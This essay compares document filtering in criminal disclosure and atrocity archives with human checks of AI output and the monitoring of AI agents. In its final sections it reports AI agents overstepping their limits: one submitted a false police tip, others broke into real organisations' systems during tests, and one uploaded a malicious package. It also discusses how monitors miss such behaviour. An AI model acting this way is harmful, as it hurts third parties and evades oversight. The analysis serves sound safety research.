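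The European judges unanimously found no violation. They took a broad view of disclosure, which included anything the authorities held that might be relevant, even if the authorities had never considered it. This would cover material a filter discarded, which the literal wording of Article 67(2) does not. But the judges said the defence needs only an effective opportunity to search the material, identify what seems relevant and examine that, not enough time to read everything.

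The judges thought Rook had such an opportunity, partly because he knew best which calls to look for. His lawyer could also have examined the files at the police station from February 2012 and asked court staff for help with the recordings. Two of his three lawyers had done little or none of the reviewing. The judges accepted that the supervision and the refusal to copy the recordings were reasonable ways to protect other people's privacy.

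This reasoning would be less convincing in many atrocity cases. Rook had managed the business and knew the people involved, whereas a commander charged over his soldiers' actions in twelve towns can't know what strangers filmed there. He may be able to give dates and places, but his lawyers would also need software that can search video and perhaps an analyst to help them use it.

### The Serious Fraud Office's missed documents

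A case brought by Britain's Serious Fraud Office (SFO) shows that searches can fail even when the defence helps to choose them. In 2020 the SFO charged three former employees of the security company G4S with fraud over electronic monitoring contracts. It held several million documents and searched them with a program called Autonomy Introspect.

HMCPSI's *An inspection of the handling and management of disclosure* (2024), by the inspectorate that reviews the SFO's work, explains that the program missed any word followed immediately by a full stop or colon unless the searcher included the punctuation mark or a wildcard. No search in the case included the punctuation until the middle of 2022. A search for "bribe" would therefore have missed an email in which the word appeared only at the end of a sentence.

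The fault mainly affected documents that mentioned a search term only once. Suppose one mention in twenty comes just before a full stop or colon. The search would miss 5% of documents with a single mention, but only about one in 8,000 of those with three, if the positions are independent. An email that clears somebody may well mention the subject only in passing.

Christopher Houssemayne du Boulay, who represented one of the defendants, writes that in summer 2022 the SFO told his team it had originally missed an important document supporting the defence "because of the punctuation". The journalist Maria Shahid reports that the same fault had affected the defence's own search terms. That September, a judge ordered the SFO to rerun most of the searches. The SFO dropped the case in March 2023, more than nine years after its investigation began. HMCPSI also blamed poor planning, staff turnover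 and bad record-keeping.

The SFO had also defined relevance narrowly at the start. At initial disclosure, its lists of relevant documents that it didn't plan to use as evidence had 27,350 entries. By the end of the case, after the defendants had set out their arguments, the lists had more than 62,000.

In February 2025, the SFO's interim director of legal services acknowledged that the search rules could have caused it to miss relevant and disclosable material in other cases. Wagstaff, in *Initial findings of our e-discovery review*, said that staff were reviewing how colleagues had constructed their searches. A year later, Luxton (2026), in *Update on the Serious Fraud Office's e-discovery review*, reported that staff had reviewed 63 of 66 past cases that ended in convictions and had found nothing that cast doubt on any of the convictions.

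This is only partly reassuring, because the SFO could have failed to disclose a useful document without making the conviction unsafe. The two updates also don't include how many documents the original searches missed or in how many cases staff reran the searches. Houssemayne du Boulay says the SFO has resisted rerunning searches in the reviews he knows about, while the SFO told Shahid that it corrected the terms wherever it needed to repeat searches.

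Luxton also announced a second fault, which the SFO had discovered in November 2025. The old system had failed to unpack some container files, such as zipped folders, so reviewers may never have had access to their contents. About 20 cases may be affected. The SFO also dropped a bribery case against two former executives of London Mining and a consultant. In that case, the fault had hidden almost 600,000 items, of which 19,000 needed review for disclosure, according to Spotlight on Corruption's *Collapse of major bribery prosecution triggers review of disclosure* (2026).

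HMCPSI had inspected the SFO's storage and processing in 2024 and judged the risk of losing material "extremely low". The inspectors were right in a sense, because the SFO still had the container files, but its staff couldn't search what was inside them.

Sampling the discards could have exposed the punctuation fault, because some of the sampled documents might have contained words the SFO had searched for. Sampling would not have revealed the container problem if staff had drawn the sample from the files in the search program. To catch that kind of fault, they would have to pick files at random from the original devices and check that each one had reached the program.

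### What Fisher recommended on AI

The British government had already asked the barrister Jonathan Fisher to review its disclosure rules. Fisher (2025) made 45 recommendations in *Disclosure in the Digital Age*. According to the government's response, the Home Office's *Modernising the Criminal Disclosure Regime* (2026), he wants investigators to use AI to find disclosable material sooner, with records that others can audit and "always under human control".

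Fisher's first recommendation is a working group of investigators, prosecutors, defence lawyers and judges to examine the available tools, how they could give the defence access to material, and how to measure their accuracy. The government agreed with the aim and, according to LSE's *Dr Jonathan Fisher KC Fraud Offences in the Digital Age* (2026), has accepted most of his disclosure recommendations and plans pilot schemes.

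The law firm Peters & Peters interprets the response as the first official approval for prosecutors to identify relevant and disclosable material without human review. That is compatible with "human control" only if control means setting up and testing the system, rather than reading what it selects. The tests would then have to measure how much of the exculpatory material the system finds. Police Professional's *Home Office backs AI-assisted disclosure reforms to reduce police bureaucracy* reports that police plan to use AI summaries of digital evidence more widely from 2027, which leaves little time to develop such tests.

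### Comparing the remedies

Agreeing on search terms is the way to involve the defence that takes the least work. It also protects privacy fairly well, because the defence receives only the documents that match. But the parties may not know how the software handles their terms, as in the G4S case, or which words people used, as in Blair and Maron's test. They could first test each search on a few documents that both sides already know are relevant. If a search for "bribe" failed to return a document that ended with that word, they would discover the punctuation fault within minutes. For video, they would have to agree on places, dates and objects, and rely on the archive's labels for all three.

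The defence is likely to find more if it can search the full collection, because lawyers can adjust each search after seeing the results of the last. This kind of searching is also expensive. The software in Rook's case cost about €4,000, but the lawyers' time usually costs more, and many defendants can't afford three lawyers.

Witness safety is a greater concern in an atrocity archive than in a bank's emails. A clip that clears the commander may also reveal who filmed it, and that person may still live in territory the commander's allies control. The European Court of Human Rights allows restrictions on the defence's access to protect witnesses from reprisals or to protect other people's fundamental rights. The restrictions must be strictly necessary, and the courts must compensate for the difficulties these cause the defence. Having the police run the searches, as in *Rook*, keeps unrelated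 material private, but the police then learn what the defence is looking for.

Publishing an estimate of the filter's recall would endanger nobody, and the sampling would take only days or weeks. But the estimate wouldn't give the commander the river clip, and an overall figure of 90% wouldn't show that the filter's recall for exculpatory items was 20%. For the estimate to be useful, the defence would have to define "exculpatory", and people outside the prosecution team would have to review the sample. A judge could then use the estimate to decide whether a more expensive search was worthwhile.

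A neutral expert could search everything without revealing witnesses to the accused or the defence's strategy to the prosecution. The SFO already does something similar with confidential communications between lawyers and clients. According to HMCPSI, staff quarantine these documents and specialist lawyers decide which investigators may see. But the investigators' own team instructs those lawyers, so a court would have to appoint the expert for the arrangement to be properly neutral. An expert would also know less about the events than the accused, and might not recognise vehicles from the accused's unit at the river.

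For atrocity trials, the best arrangement is probably for a court-appointed expert to run searches that the defence supplies in confidence. The expert would withhold any results that could put witnesses at risk and give the defence the rest, and a judge would settle disputes about what was withheld. This arrangement appears to be untested, and the archive would have to keep its collection searchable until the last appeal ends. In Iceland, the data was no longer in Clearwell when the defence asked for lists, so the prosecutor would have had to load it again.

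### What a motivated opponent adds

Prosecutors can sample the material their filter set aside, but a random sample of 3,000 items would contain none of the 160 exculpatory ones about 60% of the time. The commander's lawyers would instead choose which 3,000 to review, starting with videos from the river that day, posts by other armed groups and anything the main witness had uploaded. If their selection included half of the 160 exculpatory items, they could find up to 80.

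The commander's lawyers would also judge the videos differently. A prosecution reviewer might open the river clip and reject it because it shows no attack, but the lawyers would know why it mattered. They would also have a strong reason to keep watching after hours of dull footage. In *Einarsson*, the defendants gave an example from another Icelandic case, in which prosecutors had claimed that a bank made a loan without security. The defendants said this claim proved wrong only after the defence in that case could search certain emails. The government said it couldn't discuss the details because an appeal was pending.

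A defence search is a targeted sample, so it can't replace random sampling. The lawyers may find nothing because they ran out of time, and they have no reason to report any incriminating videos they find.

If the prosecution searches separately for exculpatory items, comparing its results with the defence's can give a rough estimate of how many both sides missed. Suppose the prosecution finds 60 in the discards, the defence finds 80, and 30 items appear on both lists. The method for comparing two archives then gives an estimated total of 60 × 80 / 30 = 160. Together they have found 110, so about 50 remain, or more if both sides overlooked the same badly labelled items. A neutral expert could make this comparison without showing either side the other's list.

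Victims usually have nobody with the defence's access to the discarded material or its motivation to search it. If a filter discards the only video of an attack that prosecutors haven't charged, defence lawyers have no reason to look for it. The archive may have to rely on its own sampling to discover that its filter misses such videos.

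## Experiments on people checking AI output

Archives seldom have the right answer for every item, so they can't measure how often their staff catch the software's mistakes. Researchers can measure this in experiments by using items with known answers or waiting until the answers emerge. Their participants read mammograms or check facts instead of watching war footage, so the error rates won't carry over directly. The more useful results are about how people's accuracy changes when software chooses what they look at or shows them its own answer.

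### One radiologist or two

Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Swedish breast screening. The MASAI trial tested whether software could choose which mammograms need a second reader. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read those that scored 9 or less, and two read the 7.2% that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score as they read, but they were told to keep the software's marks on suspicious areas hidden until they had finished their own reading.

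Nobody could know at the time which cancers the radiologists had missed. For the trial's final results, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) therefore counted *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. The interval cancer counts below come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

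| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The AI group's radiologists found 29% more cancers with almost the same number of false alarms, while doing 44% fewer readings. The difference in interval cancers could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer with AI to 18% more. The trial mainly aimed to rule out an increase in interval cancers of 20% or more, and narrowly did.

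*Sensitivity* is the medical term for recall, here 338 / (338 + 82) for the AI group. The calculation counts all 82 interval cancers as misses, but some interval cancers develop between screenings and are unavoidable, as *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* explains. It also leaves out any cancers that were visible at screening but still undiagnosed two years later.

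Because assignment was random, the two groups should have had about the same number of cancers, yet doctors found 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Chance would not usually produce a gap that large, so the radiologists working without AI probably missed dozens of cancers that had not come to light by the end of the trial. If their group also had 420, their sensitivity was 62% instead of 74%. Some of the extra cancers may have been growing too slowly to do harm, since the largest increase among invasive cancers was in the lowest grade, from 67 without AI to 100 with it.

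An archive could use the same comparison to estimate missed items without knowing how many relevant items it holds. Suppose it split 20,000 items at random between two review methods, and one found 200 relevant items while the other found 150. The second method probably missed about 50 more than the first, though given chance variation the true difference could be anywhere from about 13 to 87. This estimate excludes relevant items that both methods would miss.

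Hernström and colleagues deliberately showed radiologists the risk scores, hoping that knowing when cancer was more likely would reduce misses among high-risk mammograms and false alarms among the rest. This is a sensible way to address people's tendency to miss rare targets, but the trial can't show how much the scores helped, because the radiologists also had the marks and the second readings. The radiologists often overruled the software. They were told to call back all women in the highest 1% of risk scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they called back only 38.9% of them.

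MASAI differs from most archive filters because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports how the software version used in MASAI scored older Norwegian mammograms. The software gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but only 45.0% of interval cancers. If the same percentages applied to the 355 known cancers in MASAI's control group, a filter that passed on only top-scoring mammograms would have kept about 270. That is a recall of 76%, which any mistakes by radiologists would have lowered further.

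The trial therefore supports using a filter to decide which items get a second reviewer, but not letting it discard items unseen. Software could also check what people have rejected. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's results. Mammograms with a high enough AI score went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged them, and this did better than conventional reading. An archive could likewise hold joint discussions of high-scoring videos that its reviewers had marked as irrelevant.

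### Letting the software's confidence decide what people check

If software can flag the cases it is likely to get wrong, people can focus on those. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Human-AI Complementarity*, a study mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, using 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models. The task was to decide whether each sentence was factually accurate. An AI system searched the web and rated each sentence up to 50 times. Its answer was the most common rating, and its confidence was the share of ratings that matched that answer.

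The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences. People recruited online, working without AI, were right about 80.6% when the researchers took a majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Using the human answers for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The gain from this kind of routing is

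gain = *s* × (*h* − *a*)

where *s* is the share of items that go to people, *h* is people's accuracy on those items and *a* is the AI's. Here it is 14.6% × (71.3% − 60.5%), or about 1.6 percentage points.

People never had a chance to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes. The AI made about 236 mistakes, and only about 111 of them were among the 280 doubtful sentences. The other 125 were among sentences that the AI had rated with more confidence, so overall accuracy could not have exceeded about 93.5% even if people had made no mistakes. The researchers also chose the 62% cutoff because it worked well on these sentences, so the gain might be slightly smaller on new ones.

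Jain also led two follow-ups, which covered a wider range of tasks and found much less benefit. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used questions on general knowledge, long documents, reasoning and deception. The best routing rule had an accuracy of 69.3%, against 68.9% for GPT-5-mini alone. That is a difference of about four answers on 952 test questions, far too small to distinguish from luck in a study of this size. People alone scored 49.9%, so they could help on few questions. On the deception task, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

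*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, including whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe and whether a model was lying. Groups of three people working without AI were right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right 65.3% of the time. The people were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of questions, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right 78.0% of the time.

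No routing rule came close to that. The researchers tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and human answers. Even when they picked, for each combination, the rule that did best on the test questions, the results averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources alone. People's answers contained useful corrections, but neither the AI's confidence nor people's own reliably showed where they were.

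Of the designs in these experiments, confidence-based routing is the closest to an archive's filter followed by human verification. In both, software selects the items people check, and its answers on the rest stand without review. An archive that checks only the discards just below its cutoff assumes that the filter has low confidence whenever it is wrong. In the fact-checking study, such a check would have missed more than half of the mistakes, which is another reason to choose part of the sample at random.

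### Showing the verdict or only the evidence

Once an item reaches a person, the archive has to decide what to display beside it. Jain and colleagues tested ten versions of the fact-checking task, each with a different group of raters. One group worked without AI. The others saw either two opposing sets of arguments or some combination of the AI's search results, quotations from web pages, reasoning, verdict and confidence.

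On the 280 doubtful sentences, only search results with selected quotations significantly improved people's overall accuracy. When the AI's verdict was right, this evidence raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

Showing the AI's reasoning and verdict as well helped more when the AI was right, raising accuracy to 86%. But when the AI was wrong, raters did significantly worse than those without help, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The raters had seen several warnings that the AI might be mistaken, so warnings are apparently weak protection against a confident, well-explained wrong answer.

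With more raters per sentence, a majority vote of people who saw only the evidence was correct on 84.5% of the doubtful sentences. Using these answers raised overall accuracy to 91.3%, the best result in the study. Some of that improvement may have come from practice, because the unassisted ratings used for comparison dated from the first round and many of the same people could take part again later. By the final round, unassisted raters' accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. At that point, seeing the evidence no longer helped raters on the doubtful sentences, and seeing the full display of reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered their accuracy. An archive that tests a display on new staff should test it again once they have experience.

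Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, with explanations, on questions where its confidence was low. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. It rose 17.4 points on questions the AI had answered correctly and 5.3 points on questions it had answered incorrectly. The 5.3-point gain is small enough to be due to chance.

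Shi and colleagues showed people three possible answers in random order and hid the AI's confidence, hoping that a longer list might keep people from fixing on the AI's first choice. People shown the list were right on only 20.6% of the questions Sonnet had answered wrongly, compared with 36.7% for people without help. On a test of whether models were lying, when the AI's first choice was wrong but another listed answer was right, only 11% of those who picked a listed answer chose the right one. The comparisons were not randomised, so differences between the groups may explain part of the drop.

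This makes people a much less useful check on the AI. The unassisted groups and Sonnet were both wrong on 22% of questions, compared with the roughly 13% expected if their mistakes had been independent. Among people who saw the three suggestions, the figure was about 28%. Sonnet and Google's Gemini model were both wrong on about 25% of a slightly smaller set of questions. By this measure, people who had seen Sonnet's suggestions were no better than a second AI model at answering correctly where Sonnet was wrong.

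Both follow-ups also tried dividing questions into smaller tasks and asking people to help with the difficult ones. Xu and colleagues found that the division itself could go wrong. When the question was whether an AI was deceiving someone in a conversation about gardening, the model might produce only questions about gardening advice and none about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. Similarly, software in an archive could assign a reviewer to identify the vehicles in a video when the important question is who gave the order to fire.

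Evidence also helps people less if they have already seen the verdict. In the second of two experiments in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), participants read long answers from GPT-4 and then researched them online. They became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. By contrast, when Jain's raters saw only search results and quotations, they had no verdict to confirm.

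An archive could give reviewers evidence without a verdict by showing them the frames that caused a video's high score beside reference pictures of several munitions, and leaving out the label "cluster munition". The software would still choose the frames, so reviewers would need access to the whole video.

### Critiques and debates

Software can point out possible flaws in an answer instead of giving one. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to criticise summaries of texts, and the critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. OpenAI applied the idea to code in 2024 with a model called CriticGPT. According to Jain and colleagues, CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. A critic model has the same trade-off as a filter, because one that reports more flaws also tends to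 invent more.

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed *debate*, a method in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose. Researchers often compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one AI argues for a single answer that may be right or wrong.

The first of Recchia's experiments tested a simple version of debate. Each of 192 people answered four difficult two-choice questions on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. They could question GPT-3.5, which they knew was usually but not always right. They scored 55% before talking to the model and 71% afterwards. The model alone would have scored 75%, so they would have done better by copying its answers.

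Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. They were more accurate than the others on questions the model had got wrong, but not significantly more accurate overall. This would be expected if reading both sides makes people more sceptical in general, so that they reject more of the model's errors but also some of its correct answers.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a clearer benefit for claims about COVID-19, on which many people already have strong views. Human judges' accuracy rose by 6.9% after a debate and fell by 1.3% after consultancy.

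*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment, with 507 people across five versions of the task. It tested debate on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements in three short turns each. Among people who judged a debate on their own, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among those with a single AI adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

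The improvement is encouraging, but the debate group's final score of 57.6% is not clearly better than the 50% judges could have scored by guessing, because the percentages imply a group of 92 people. The debate group also started almost ten points lower than the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. It finished about nine points higher than the consultancy group, but with groups of this size that gap could be due to chance.

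Combining several people's judgements helped more. Carro and colleagues grouped the judges and weighted their votes by confidence, and accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussing the debate with each other did not improve people's accuracy, which was 63.0% before they talked and 62.2% afterwards. An archive with three reviewers for a disputed video may therefore do better to collect their judgements separately than to have them agree on one.

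Replacing the human judges with AI is riskier. With no beliefs planted in advance, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%. Chance could explain the fall. In panels of identical models, a judge in the minority was more likely to give up a right answer than to correct a wrong one. More varied panels reversed this pattern.

Debate did not help in Jain's fact-checking study, where raters who saw arguments for both verdicts did no better than those without AI. Those raters could also research the sentence online. This may explain some of the difference from Carro's results, because opposing arguments are probably most useful to someone who can't easily check the facts. An analyst who can watch the original video and compare it with a satellite image has a better way to settle most questions than reading arguments.

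Document review can resemble consultancy. The expert in the opioid lawsuits who changed ten decisions had read the software's reasons for only one side. Asking the software to argue both for and against relevance would have been fairer but slower. Debate is more like the contest between prosecution and defence than like filtering, and it can't correct a filter's misses unless somebody first retrieves the discarded items.

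### When people and software do better together

In 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023, people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone, according to a review by Vaccaro and colleagues that Recchia and colleagues cite. People working with AI tended to beat both when people alone were more accurate than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

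The newer experiments show how much the design matters:

| What people did | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated doubtful sentences without help (Jain) | 80.6% | 87.7% | 89.3% |
| Rated doubtful sentences with evidence (Jain) | 80.6% | 87.7% | 91.3% |
| Answered questions chosen by routing (Xu) | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% |
| Questioned the AI, then answered (Recchia) | 55% | 75% | 71% |
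| Saw three AI suggestions, then answered (Shi) | 62.5% | 65.3% | 61.7% |
| Helped with parts of each question (Shi) | 62.5% | 63.4% | 64.5% |

The rows come from different tasks, so results can only be compared within each row. The clearest gains came when people handled only the items on which they were more accurate than the AI and formed their own view of the evidence. When people had the final say on every question, they accepted many of the AI's wrong answers and overruled some of its right ones.

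People's own knowledge also matters. In an earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who consulted a language model did better than people or the model alone. This suggested that people could find the model's mistakes by questioning it. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people were less likely to be right when they had talked to the model for more than one turn. Many may have copied the model's answer only when they didn't know the answer themselves, a strategy that works only as long as people can answer questions that the model can't.

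Verification by archive analysts such as SJAC's is often closer to the favourable cases in Vaccaro's review than most of these experiments are. Most participants outside the MASAI mammography trial were members of the public without specialist training. Experts may be better at resisting a wrong suggestion, but MASAI can't show whether they are, because it did not compare how radiologists read with and without the software's marks when the software was wrong.

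An archive could test its reviewers with videos whose contents it had already established. It would randomly assign staff to see the filter's label, only the evidence, or neither, then compare their accuracy on videos the filter had got wrong. It would need about 120 judgements of such videos in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the one in Shi's study, from 36.7% to 20.6%. If the filter was wrong about one video in ten, each group would need to make about 1,200 judgements, or 3,600 in all. At the pace of SJAC's analysts in 2019, this would take less than two weeks.

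## Where the comparison with overseeing AI systems holds and where it fails

AI developers now also have archives too large for anyone to read in full. Their models increasingly work as *agents*, which browse websites, run code and fill in forms, sometimes for hours without a person stepping in. Each run leaves a transcript of what the model wrote and did, and developers use software to choose which transcripts people see.

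### How developers choose what people see

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers followed by a human response. The first layer uses *activation probes*, small classifiers that read a model's internal signals instead of its text. The next three are an AI reviewer, an AI agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation. An archive usually has one filter before people take over. If each of four layers received only what the previous one passed on and kept 95% of the serious cases, about 81% would reach a person.

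Monitoring coverage has grown quickly. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra, reports that the company monitors all internal use of the model and all outside use in which the model operates tools. Anthropic had a larger gap in coverage. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it watched some high-risk tests in real time, but for most tests it ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has since widened its monitoring.

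Figures on flags are less complete. According to LLMBase's summary of what OpenAI published in March 2026, an earlier monitor for coding agents raised moderate alerts that needed human review in about 1,000 conversations. Many came from staff deliberately provoking bad behaviour, and none reached the highest severity. The monitor also flagged everything that employees had reported through formal channels. That is encouraging, but it measures recall only against cases people had already noticed, as with the known undocumented stops in New York.

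The behaviour these monitors are meant to detect is much rarer than evidence in an atrocity archive. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company's monitoring found fewer than one response in 10,000 that got around a restriction and fewer than one in 500,000 that was clearly dishonest. At the second rate, the filter from the million-item example would send reviewers about 50,000 responses to find two dishonest ones. For half of the flagged responses to be dishonest, the filter's false-alarm rate would have to be about two in a million. The true rates could be higher, because these figures exclude anything the monitoring missed.

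A fall in flags is hard to interpret because the monitor may be missing more misbehaviour. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, but OpenAI also reports that Astra is harder to monitor. If the monitor's recall had dropped from 90% to 45%, flags would have halved with no change in behaviour. OpenAI's other tests suggest that Astra behaves better, so lower recall probably doesn't explain the whole fall, but the flag count alone can't show how much of it came from better behaviour.

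None of these figures measures recall in ordinary use. OpenAI does list three methods an archive manager would recognise for checking its monitors: testing them on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, auditing current internal traffic, and having people try to defeat them. If the audits include traffic that no layer flagged, they do the same job as sampling an archive's discards.

Human reviewers also miss problems. Anthropic uses automated monitors to find faulty training tasks, such as those a model can cheat on, and people decide what to do about each flag. By spring 2026, the company was creating tasks faster than it could vet them. It froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use. It later found that reviewers had wrongly dismissed some flags as false alarms, which kept flawed tasks in training longer. The reviewers in the opioid lawsuits made the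 same kind of mistake.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was inventing example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model filled in the tip form for a real case, writing "I may have information regarding this case", according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

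Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about the false tip until Anthropic told them. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), Anthropic contacted them on 7 October. That was 81 days after the model sent the form. Two days later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) listed submitting a sensitive form on a real website as one of four kinds of unintended action. The company judged the impact of the cases it had found so far to be minimal.

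The spam label limited the harm, but it also kept the tip away from the people most likely to complain. Even a detective who opened it might have seen only a vague message from a member of the public. The transcript would have clearly shown that the model filled in a police form without any information about a murder. The failure came from the volume of material to review, since almost anyone who saw the transcript could have judged it correctly.

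Some archive practices would have been more useful than others:

| Practice | Would it have found the tip sooner? |
|---|---|
| Random sample of unflagged runs | Unlikely for a single tip: a 1% sample has a 1% chance of including it |
| Second reviewer | No, if nobody had selected the run for review |
| Targeted search of logged actions | Probably, if it listed every form sent to an outside website |
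| Search by an outside party | Possibly, but the police had no reason to look |

A random sample would have done better if the model often submitted real forms. If it did so in one run out of 200, a sample of 600 runs would have had a 95% chance of including at least one. The targeted search is much better for finding a single event. Software could have listed every form sent to an outside website, and staff could have started with those sent to police forces, courts and hospitals, without needing to work out why the model sent them.

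This is easier to see in hindsight. The Rio researchers built their detector for abandoned cameras only after finding one, and someone at Anthropic would similarly have had to think of web forms as a risk. A broader search for any action that changed something outside the test would have covered police tips without anyone predicting them.

### Incidents that the first search missed

A more serious set of incidents began with cybersecurity tests in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In six runs, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations.

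The earliest of these incidents happened in April, but Anthropic didn't look for them until 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own. Anthropic then searched 141,006 runs and identified all three by the next day. A random sample of 3,000 runs would have had only about a 12% chance of including any of the six runs involved, so searching for signs of internet access was the right choice.

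In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, staff found a set of runs with internet access that the search had missed. These included a fourth incident, from January. The Serious Fraud Office had a similar problem with its unopened container files.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access cut these to 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. A person spending one minute on each would have needed about 90 years of full-time work. The new search found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar severity.

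Finding all four again is a useful check but weak evidence of high recall. The four were not a random sample of serious incidents, because the people who designed the wider search already knew about them. Even if they had been, the exact 95% confidence interval for recall would run from about 40% to 100%.

### Judging a single transcript

People can often judge AI transcripts well, as Syrian analysts can judge a video from Aleppo. In one of the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. An experienced engineer could recognise that as harmful, although the incident runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours and produced a lot to read.

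The model's reasons were harder to judge. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and in July Anthropic concluded that this belief explained its actions. By September the company thought the model's reasoning had been biased towards believing it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it wasn't. Anthropic regretted making such strong claims based on what the model had written.

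*Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025) also supports this caution. It compared ways of predicting, from a model's reasoning, whether its final answer would be safe. A simple classifier using the model's internal signals significantly outperformed every method that relied on the written reasoning, which could mislead both people and software.

War crimes prosecutors have a similar difficulty, since a video can show who fired without showing what he intended. Unlike prosecutors, AI researchers can restart a model from the middle of a run, change one fact and see what it does. This gives them much better evidence about the model's motives than its own account does. When Anthropic added clues that an attack was unauthorised, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. With Mythos 5, making it clearer that the environment was real hardly changed the model's actions until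 the evidence became unambiguous.

### Whether the truth becomes known

In some ways AI developers start with better records. A transcript normally contains every command a model gave, while the thousands of hours of Rio body-camera footage don't show a single killing. Developers can also create many test cases with known answers, which makes it much easier for them to measure a monitor's recall.

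Those tests cover only the failures somebody thought to include. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. A model may also behave differently in a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses whether test results hold outside the test and whether models can tell they are being tested.

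Events outside the transcript can be harder to discover. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using AI to find failures from users' responses. That should help when a customer complains about a deleted file, but there was no customer to complain in Philadelphia.

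### How much time there is

Atrocity archives receive videos after the killings in them have happened, so investigators can usually spend a few weeks checking where a video was filmed. Delay can still do damage, because witnesses die and suspects disappear. But the malicious package that Mythos 5 uploaded was online for only about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it in that time, so a careful human review the next morning would have been too late to prevent this.

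Anthropic has built a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment, or unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI similarly says its safeguards must detect and contain harmful actions quickly. These safeguards work more like YouTube removing a video before anyone has watched it than like an archive setting one aside for review.

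A false alarm in an archive wastes a few minutes of an analyst's time, but one from a monitor that blocks an AI system's actions stops legitimate work. If the monitor wrongly blocked one harmless action in a thousand, and its mistakes were independent, it would interrupt about 39% of harmless 500-action runs. Developers may need to reserve blocking for a small number of dangerous actions and use slower review for the rest, where the lessons from archives are more relevant.

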